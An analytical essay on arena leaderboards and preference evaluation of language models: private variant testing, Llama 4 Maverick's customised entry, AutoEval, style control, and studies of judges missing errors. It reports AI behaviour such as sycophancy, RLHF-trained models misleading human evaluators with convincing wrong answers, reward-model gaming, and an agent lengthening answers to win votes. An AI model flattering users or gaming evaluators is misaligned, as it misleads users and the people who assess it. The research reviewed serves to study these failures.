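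Each variant's measured rating includes some luck, so the highest of several is likely to be inflated by good luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model, also submitted by the researchers, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

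LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. Singh and colleagues wouldn't disagree, since a developer exploits that noise by picking the higher score.

The two sides disagreed more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, though elsewhere they reported about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new votes arrived.

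LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes, the typical error in a rating is about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good models should be rated about 14 points too high. New votes would correct this error.

Variants can also differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average, and new votes won't remove that lead. LMArena sees picking the best variant as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if the model voters prefer is also the most useful, but a developer could equally be selecting for a tone that voters enjoy.

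In an earlier reply, Arena pointed out that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison was unconvinced, arguing that companies could still test dozens of models and publish only the winner's score, which gives them a strong incentive to game the system.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data, which companies collect when their models take part. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training examples from zero to 70%, a model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how the model would do with Arena's voters.

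After the dispute, LMArena kept private testing but changed how it reports the results. Its September 2025 policy lets any developer test several variants, if there is room, and withdraw them. If a model collected its votes before release, LMArena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

By then LMArena had already dealt with a more visible case. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with votes earned by an "experimental" version. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users of the public version soon noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Arena.

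Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and said it would update its rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules at the time hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions, and Meta said it was experimenting with different variants. Neowin reported that the public version ranked below rivals that were already months old.

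The two Maverick models presumably had the same size and pretraining. If so, the drop shows how far tuning for voters' tastes can move a model up the leaderboard.

### Arena's paid evaluations

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company that sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, which it offers to businesses, AI labs and developers as a way to learn their models' strengths and weaknesses from Arena visitors' feedback. Customers also get samples of that feedback so they can check the results.

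SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by January 2026 the service was earning at a rate of more than $30 million a year. In June, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the rate had passed $100 million. Constantin (2026) notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that customers pay for what they use, so the company can't count on the same income every year.

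Angelopoulos describes the revenue as a way to keep the platform free and independent, but it also makes Arena dependent on companies that want to rank highly. That dependence isn't evidence that payments affect the rankings, and Arena would have little to sell if people stopped trusting the rankings. More likely, paying customers learn more about what voters like and tune their models accordingly, which could raise their ratings even under fair rules.

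### Predicting votes with AutoEval

Arena introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEval estimates a new model's rating before people have voted on it, using a reward model trained on millions of past votes. Arena says this takes under an hour, compared with days for human votes. Arena also says it replaces the estimates once enough people have voted.

To rate a new model, AutoEval takes prompts and answers from recent battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model then scores each new answer and an existing answer to the same prompt. The difference between the two scores becomes a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for the new model and 0.3 for its opponent. Arena combines these votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ratings in the usual way.

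Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and rating models released later. The rank correlation between AutoEval's ratings and those from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time for pairs of models more than 10 points apart, and every time for pairs more than 15 points apart. Arena ran this test itself, but it sensibly used newer models, so the reward model couldn't have learned from votes on them.

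A correlation this high can still leave errors that matter near the top of the ranking. If models' ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points, a typical error of 10 points is compatible with a correlation of 0.98. Arena's results for pairs of models are more useful because they show how large a gap has to be before AutoEval is reliable. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full evaluation with human votes.

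AutoEval can also rank models accurately without predicting individual votes especially well. Over thousands of prompts, errors in favour of a model tend to cancel out errors against it. They won't cancel out if the reward model consistently overrates some trait of the evaluated model's responses.

The test shows that AutoEval can predict how Arena's visitors will vote, but it doesn't show whether those votes favor good answers. If visitors tended to choose confident mistakes over cautious, correct answers, a reward model with the same bias would match their later votes better than one that checked the facts, and the correlation would be just as high. The test also can't show whether people who don't use Arena would choose the same models.

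AutoEval could become less accurate as developers start tuning their models for it. Models can learn to score well with a reward model without giving good answers, which is why InstructGPT's training included a penalty. The models in Arena's test came out before AutoEval launched, so their developers could not have tuned them for it.

### Base models and arena ratings

LMArena's policy doesn't mention base models. A base model with public weights would meet its requirement that listed models be publicly available. But the site is designed for chat, and the analyses and disputes above concern models tuned to work as assistants.

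*RSI Arena* shows the practical difficulty of including a base model in a human vote. Its ten agents all started from an NVIDIA base model that had never learned to produce the token that ends a reply, so its replies didn't stop. Huang, Wang and colleagues ran the base model on the same benchmarks as the tuned models but left it out of the human vote.

A rating on a leaderboard of assistants can't show how much tuning improved a model, because voters never compare the model with the base model it started from. Adding the base model to the leaderboard might not give a precise answer. If it lost 99% of its votes against the tuned version, the gap would be about 800 points, but a few chance wins would change that estimate a lot. If it lost every vote to every opponent, the Bradley-Terry model would have no finite rating for it.

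Arena-style ratings are better evidence about different ways of tuning the same base model. In *RSI Arena*, the model tuned by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was at first 207 points below NVIDIA's own tuned version, after an adjustment for length and formatting. DeepSeek then received people's votes on its model and had three more days to train it. The gap shrank to 35 points, and NVIDIA's predicted win rate against it fell from 77% to 55%. The exact figures are uncertain because each set of ratings covered 11 models with only about 800 votes in the first set and 1,100 in the second. But the model's size and pretraining stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

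Leaderboards can also show the effect of size among tuned models. Llama 3 70B is nearly nine times the size of Llama 3 8B and has a 64.7% win rate against it, which is equivalent to a 105-point lead. In 2022, tuning GPT-3 without changing its size produced a 301-point gain. This fits the view that tuning mattered more than size, but the two figures come from different voters, prompts and generations of models. To compare the effects properly, the same people would have to vote on base and tuned versions of both sizes.

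## Whether preference tracks helpfulness and accuracy

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether her landlord can keep her deposit because of a worn carpet. An answer looks helpful if it is clear and addresses her question. It is correct if it accurately states the law where she lives. It benefits her if it helps her get her money back or stops her from making a claim she would lose. These three qualities often occur together, but a vote directly records only how the answer looked to the voter. A lead in the ratings is therefore evidence of accuracy only to the extent that voters notice mistakes.

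Voters don't need expertise to notice when an answer ignores the request, such as a list of writing exercises given to someone who asked for a story about a frog. Much of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 came from avoiding failures like this. Labelers also found fewer invented facts in InstructGPT's answers to closed-domain tasks, so preference and accuracy moved in the same direction in that study. Voters have a harder time judging when both answers do what the prompt asked but one of them is wrong.

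### Professionals judging professional work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses judges who can check the work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reprints one of them, in which an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band. Another technician can check that the plan puts the drummer's monitor speaker at about the 10 o'clock position and numbers the speakers counterclockwise from stage right, as the task requires.

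For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. They had the original request and its reference files, spent over an hour on each comparison on average, and wrote down their reasons. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders may still have recognised some models, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

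Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study. Graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the professional's or better. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, again with expert human judges. A later conference poster on *GDPval* puts the top model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not specify who the judges were.

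All of these figures count ties as successes, so a model with a score of 85% might have won 65% of comparisons and tied 20%, or won 45% and tied 40%. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, charts the share of outright wins separately.

The graders' reasons suggest that they were mostly responding to real faults. When they preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok, for instance, often failed to provide a promised file. But the most accurate model, GPT-5, didn't come first. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it was particularly good at calculations and following instructions, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude Opus 4.1, which came first, was particularly good at layout. It is reasonable to consider layout when judging a slide deck for a client,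 where a chart that runs off the page is a defect, but this means that a high GDPval score can't be read as a high accuracy score.

Experts also disagree. In GDPval, two expert graders agreed 71% of the time, about as often as the labelers who trained InstructGPT, so a single expert's vote on a close pair is weak evidence. The experts may still have been better judges than the labelers, because files that take a professional a day to produce are harder to compare than a few paragraphs of text.

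### What a loss costs the user

A vote doesn't record how bad the losing work was, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that included a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In about another 26%, the expert considered the work unusable. In 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. In the rest, nearly half, the work was usable but the human's was stronger. Much of this losing work would still have been useful to someone with no professional at hand.

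The researchers also estimated how much time a professional would save by letting a model try each task first. If the model's version beats the human one, the professional uses it. If not, the professional does the whole task. The expected time is:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

On average, the professional would take $H = 404$ minutes alone, and reviewing the model's work takes $R = 109$ minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a person, so its time $M$ was between 4 and 5 minutes, and its win rate $w$ in this analysis was 39%. The expected time is about 360 minutes, roughly 11% less than the professional would take alone.

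Almost all the remaining time goes to reviewing the model's work and redoing what failed. At these review times, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons before it saves any time. GPT-4o won 12.5%, so trying it first would have added about an hour to the average task. If a model's work were good enough 85% of the time, the task would take about 174 minutes by the same formula, less than half the time the professional needs alone.

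The formula probably understates the benefit, because a professional could often repair a usable draft instead of starting again. But it assumes that the reviewer catches every bad piece of work, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes. GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Real requests often lack such details, so a user may get less from a model than its win rate suggests.

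### From expert judges to a panel of models

Hour-long comparisons by professionals are expensive, and the most recent GDPval results come from a cheaper version. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports ratings from this version, GDPval-AA, but no win rate against professionals. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs each model on the 220 tasks. A "judge panel" then compares the results, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the panel consists of three leading language models, and version 2 of the scale placed the human experts' work at about 1,000 points.

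If that is right, the ratings can be checked against OpenAI's April results, which were 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 points implies that it would beat a professional 94% of the time, and Gemini's 962 implies 45%. Counting ties as successes could explain Gemini's higher April figure, but it makes GPT-5.5's lower one harder to explain. The panel seems to put the models further apart than the earlier comparisons did, though the models may also have had different tools in the two tests.

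By late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the GDPval-AA leaderboard with 1,866 points, nine ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full and ten ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The scale used to be anchored to people but is now anchored to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The ratings are useful for comparing models, but they aren't expert judgments and don't measure how often a professional would accept the work.

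### Answers with deliberate mistakes

Researchers can test whether judges notice errors by adding errors to answers deliberately. In Wu and Aji (2023), *Style Over Substance*, GPT-4 wrote twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and others were correct but written as if by an English learner. Each kind had versions of about 100 and 50 words. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had not made the intended mistakes.

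The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The human judges were 377 American crowd workers and 20 people with a master's degree or higher, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The crowd workers had to wait at least 20 seconds before voting, and the experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. GPT-4 and Claude 1 also judged the answers. The table gives ratings on the chess-style scale for five of the twelve kinds of answer.

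| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1,025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 |

The crowd workers' ratings imply that they would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time. Even when both answers were long, they would choose the correct one over the one with major errors only 59% of the time. Many of them probably didn't read closely. The crowd workers and the experts agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 means chance agreement.

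The experts did much better. Their ratings imply that they would choose the long correct answer over the one with major errors about 83% of the time. They also rated the short correct answer above the one with major errors, but they judged only 200 comparisons, so chance could explain that smaller gap.

Wu and Aji found that judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones, but this depends on the judge and the error. Experts clearly preferred answers with bad grammar to answers with major factual errors, crowd workers rated the two almost equally, and GPT-4 preferred the answers with major errors. GPT-4 sometimes favoured an answer with major errors over a short correct one even after pointing the errors out. To favour the correct answer, a judge has to notice the errors and also treat them as worse than brevity.

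Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4's judgments of accuracy much better but did not significantly improve those of the crowd workers. A separate question about accuracy can stop a judge from letting other qualities make up for errors, but it can't help a judge who hasn't noticed the errors.

### Confident and convincing mistakes

Mistakes usually appear in the same fluent prose as the rest of an answer, and its tone can affect whether people notice them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by generating answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asking people to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted people's error marking, and people also preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

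Asking the same people to rate accuracy is an unreliable check on their preferences. If a confident tone makes people both prefer an answer and miss its mistakes, their accuracy ratings will agree with their votes and seem to confirm them.

The same researchers found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. It needn't always do so, as InstructGPT's habit of hedging shows.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, then compared the verdicts with the known answers. The tasks were difficult reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS. For the reading questions, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena data.

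After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks, though nobody had intended to train them to deceive. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as right rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems.

A developer who looked only at people's approval would have concluded that the training had worked. The time limit matters because someone with an afternoon could run a program on many inputs and find the fault. But few people voting on a chat website will spend even ten minutes on an answer.

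These three experiments all predate 2025, so their error rates can't be applied to the assistants of 2026. Newer models make fewer blatant mistakes for judges to miss, but the mistakes that remain are more likely to be ones a reader can't spot. The tenant would dismiss advice to take up Floga, but she could easily accept a wrong deadline for filing her claim.

### Sycophancy

In the experiments so far, judges mostly failed to notice mistakes. With sycophancy, they can prefer an answer because of its mistake. An answer that tells the tenant she is obviously in the right will please her even if she is wrong.

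*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five of the assistants tested. The assistants often abandoned a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure, and they praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it. In a collection of human preference judgments, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

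OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

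Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The trial therefore measured users' approval correctly but still supported the wrong decision. The update combined several changes, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

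Users can also approve of responses that don't serve their interests when no fact is in dispute. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

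Participants who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so it would have won in a preference study.

The experiment measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not how their relationships turned out. Some of them were probably in the right, and agreement may have been good advice for them. But the sycophantic model would have agreed with them either way, so its agreement was not evidence that they were right. Users may be worse judges of such advice than labelers, who have no stake in who was at fault.

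### When a vote is evidence of correctness

Judges who often miss mistakes can still produce an accurate ranking of models. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks with known answers. They offer this finding in response to the concern that pairwise comparisons mainly reward style.

Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is right on 28% of the questions, and only B is right on 18%. When only one model is right, judges choose the correct answer 60% of the time. When both are right or both are wrong, they choose at random. A then wins 51% of the votes. With about 10,000 votes, that is enough to put A ahead, even though judges chose the wrong answer in 40% of the cases where only one was correct.

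The result changes if B's mistakes are more convincing than A's. Suppose judges choose A's correct answer 45% of the time when B is wrong, but still choose B's correct answer 60% of the time when A is wrong. A's share of the votes falls to about 47%, so B leads despite being less accurate. Collecting more votes would make B's lead look more certain without correcting the error.

Remeli and Hardt's finding is therefore good evidence that careless judging alone doesn't necessarily make a ranking unreliable. It is less reassuring about a model trained on the judges' own preferences, because Wen and colleagues found that such training can make a model's mistakes more convincing without making the model more accurate. The finding also doesn't help the tenant, who has to decide whether to trust one answer and can't average over thousands.

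Whether a single vote is informative depends partly on the judge's knowledge of the subject. A master's degree was enough to spot Floga, but it wouldn't help someone judge a stage plan. The time judges spend also matters. Wu and Aji's crowd workers could vote after 20 seconds, while GDPval's graders typically took over an hour, but the studies also differ in their judges and tasks, so they can't show how much difference time makes.

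Access to the source material can partly make up for a lack of expertise. Anyone with enough patience can check a summary against the original article, but the tenant would first have to find the relevant law.

In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that took a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. Longer work also takes longer to check, so models tend to do worst where judges need the most time to find the mistakes.

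Judges can agree and still be wrong, since they may all have missed the same mistake. A better check is to include answers with known errors in the comparisons, as Wu and Aji did, and count how often the judges catch them. Those errors should resemble the ones that current models make, because a judge who catches an obvious error may still miss a plausible one, such as a wrong filing deadline.

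## How much length, formatting and tone affect preference

A voter who can't tell whether an answer is correct can still notice how long it is, whether it has headings and how friendly it sounds. Researchers at several arenas have tried to measure how strongly votes correlate with these features, and what the rankings would look like without their influence.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

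In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the predicted win rate depends only on the two models' scores. Style control adds a term for each measured difference between their answers:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(\theta_i - \theta_j + \sum_f \gamma_f\, z_f\Big)$$

Here $z_f$ is how much more of feature $f$, such as length or bold text, model $i$'s answer has than model $j$'s, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's weight. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the scores and the weights together. If voters tend to choose longer answers, a model that writes long answers gets a lower score than it would without the length term, which accounts for some of its wins.

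Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, brought this method to the leaderboard in August 2024. They divide each difference by the two answers' total:

$$d_f = \frac{f_i - f_j}{f_i + f_j}$$

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, $d_f$ is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second. $d_f$ is then rescaled so that one unit of $z_f$ is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers in the data. This puts length and headings on the same scale.

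*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, leaving out ties. The study standardised the plain difference between the answers without dividing by the total, so its weights aren't directly comparable with Arena's. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Between two equally rated models, this raises the odds from 1 to 1.19, for a win rate of 1.19/2.19, or about 54%. That is equivalent to a rating lead of $400 \log_{10} 1.19$, or about 30 points.

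Suppose model B's style-controlled rating is 50 points above model A's. B would win about 57% of votes between answers with the same formatting. But if A's answers have two standard deviations more bold text, A gains 60 points and wins about 51.5% of votes. A would then rank first on an ordinary leaderboard but second on a style-controlled one.

### Length and tone on Arena

In *Does style matter?*, published by LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, Li and colleagues measured each answer's length in tokens and counted its headers, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Each weight is a change in log-odds, so multiplying by 174 converts it to rating points. One standard deviation of extra length went with about 43 points, while the same increase in any formatting feature went with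 no more than about 5.

When the researchers left length out, the three formatting weights rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056. Their sum, 0.211, is not far below the weight of length on its own, 0.267. Longer answers usually contain more lists and bold text, so voters' preference for them can be attributed to either length or formatting. The small formatting weights found when length is included are therefore weak evidence that voters ignore formatting.

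Adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when the adjustment covered length alone, but to 8th when it covered formatting alone. A feature with a small weight can still change a model's rank a lot if the model's responses are unusual in that feature, and Claude 3 Opus presumably used much less formatting than its rivals.

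Arena later also adjusted for the number of emoji and the tone of replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the replies by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena says this is probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them, and a polite reply doesn't do what they asked. These win rates also don't control for which models wrote the replies. If the more capable models were also more cheerful, some of the cheerful replies' 64% win rate came from capability rather than tone.

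### Features that occur together

The French data show how much an estimate can depend on which other features the analysis includes. When Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed bold text alone, it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% when they added headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they also added length and several measures of language. The estimate for lists fell from 17% to about 2%, and chance could explain the remaining 2%.

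Varied vocabulary had the largest positive weight of any feature in the full analysis. It was measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, and an answer's odds of winning were 17% higher for each standard deviation increase. This measure is almost unrelated to total length. It may partly reflect content, since an answer that names specific dishes, streets or laws uses more different words than a general one.

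Length itself was associated with 8% higher odds of being preferred in the full analysis, but with 45% higher odds among shorter answers and 6% among longer ones. Extra text probably adds more to a short answer than to a long one.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In an analysis of formatting alone, it was associated with 30% higher odds of a model winning the vote when the user voted after one message, and 7% higher odds after several. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what each model can do. But users choose whether to continue, so shorter and longer conversations may differ in other ways.

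*RSI Arena* had ten AI agents each tune the same base model, and applied Arena's method to much smaller sets of votes. The table shows the weights that Huang and colleagues report, converted to rating points per standard deviation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) |
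| List items | 5 | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) |
| Headers | 4 | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) |
| Bold text | 3 | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) |

The intervals are too wide to show that voters changed their minds about bold text between the rounds. Either length and lists both affected votes in both rounds, or one was a proxy for the other.

A simple count makes the effect of length look much bigger. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round, equivalent to a lead of about 164 rating points. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. But the models that wrote longer answers may also have been better, and a simple count can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

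The agents noticed the pattern when they received people's votes. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and encouraged its model to write more. The median answer from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's style-controlled rating rose by 172 points. On benchmarks, the model closed only another 4% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's tuned version.

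Style control is supposed to remove the benefit of length, so this gain needs explaining. The longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted. Or the formula may under-correct for very short answers, because it gives length the same weight whether answers are short or long, while in the French data length seems to matter most when answers are short. Length can't explain everything, though, because the median for the model tuned by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305 and the model still stayed level with NVIDIA's version.

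### Experiments that change the style

Longer answers win more often in arena votes, but the votes can't show whether lengthening a particular answer would help it win. A longer reply about a wine stain might win because it looks thorough, or because it warns against hot water. Controlling for which model wrote the reply doesn't solve this, since the same model may write more when it has more useful information to give.

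In Wu and Aji's experiment with deliberate errors, crowd workers rated the long correct answers 121 points above the short ones, and experts rated them 133 points above. The experts caught most major errors, so they probably weren't just rewarding length. But the longer answers presumably contained more information, so the preference for them may partly reflect that information rather than length itself.

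Rewriting answers comes closer to isolating style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, they slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and being chosen.

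That average covers features as different as jargon and lists. Language models used as judges or reward models favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on lists only about 15% of the time, so people seem to have usually chosen the list too. This is better evidence than arena votes that people favour formatting itself, although a list may also be easier to use than a paragraph with the same facts.

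Tone has been tested more directly, though people didn't compare answers side by side. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 312 people to a friendly or a direct version of the same chatbot, which helped them find an embassy on a map. They then rated their satisfaction with the conversation on a scale from 19 to 133. The friendly version averaged about 102 and the direct one about 96. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the friendly chatbot would be more satisfied about 60% of the time.

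People enjoyed the conversation more when the tone was friendly, but tone made no significant difference to how helpful or natural they found the chatbot, or to whether they would rather have asked a human. Whether friendliness affects preference therefore depends partly on what people are asked.

The friendly chatbot may also have been more useful. With it, 76% of people found the embassy, compared with 62% with the direct one. Derner and colleagues had told the friendly version to encourage people, add remarks about landmarks and repeat directions when someone seemed confused. Repeating directions gives practical help as well as changing the tone. A third group, who got written directions and no chatbot, did best.

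### Language models as judges

Many developers test new models with an LLM judge because it is faster and cheaper than asking people. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a feature such as bold text and removed it to make pairs that differed only in that feature. As the judge, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version in 89.5% of 200 pairs, counting ties as half. It favoured the version with emoji in about 87% of pairs and the version with lists in about 76%.

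Zhang and colleagues say that people are strongly biased towards certain formats too. In the Arena votes they cite, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, and some kinds of formatting were more common in the preferred answers. This evidence shows only an association, because they did not show people pairs of answers that differed only in format.

A reward model can learn a bias toward lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on examples with no lists, and it chose responses with lists 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when they added examples that favoured lists, which made up 0.7% of the data. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. A mild preference for lists among labelers could therefore produce an assistant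 that uses them everywhere.

LLM judges also choose sycophantic answers more often than people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested how LLM judges weigh style against other qualities. They used ArenaHard, in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style. Across the models they tested, the overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with style scores, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

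The same judge gave all the scores, so the correlation may be high because its overall judgment of an answer influenced the style score. Feuer and colleagues' second test is more convincing because they altered the answers. The table shows how much each change lowered the model's overall score.

| Change to every answer | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
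| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

Most people would probably reject an obnoxious assistant as well. A judge that penalises brevity nearly five times as heavily as a false statement is much harder to defend. The compressed answers may have lost some useful explanation, although the instructions were to keep every factual claim. Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following or safety.

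Across eight leading models, Chatbot Arena's results, which come from people's votes, had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. The correlation was 0.40 for ArenaHard, which uses an LLM judge. Eight models are too few for a precise comparison, but the result fits the evidence that style sways LLM judges more easily than people.

An LLM judge also tends to favour its own answers, partly because of their style. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting the answers in a humorous style lowered the measured self-preference of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8.4% to 5.9%. The remaining self-preference may come from content.

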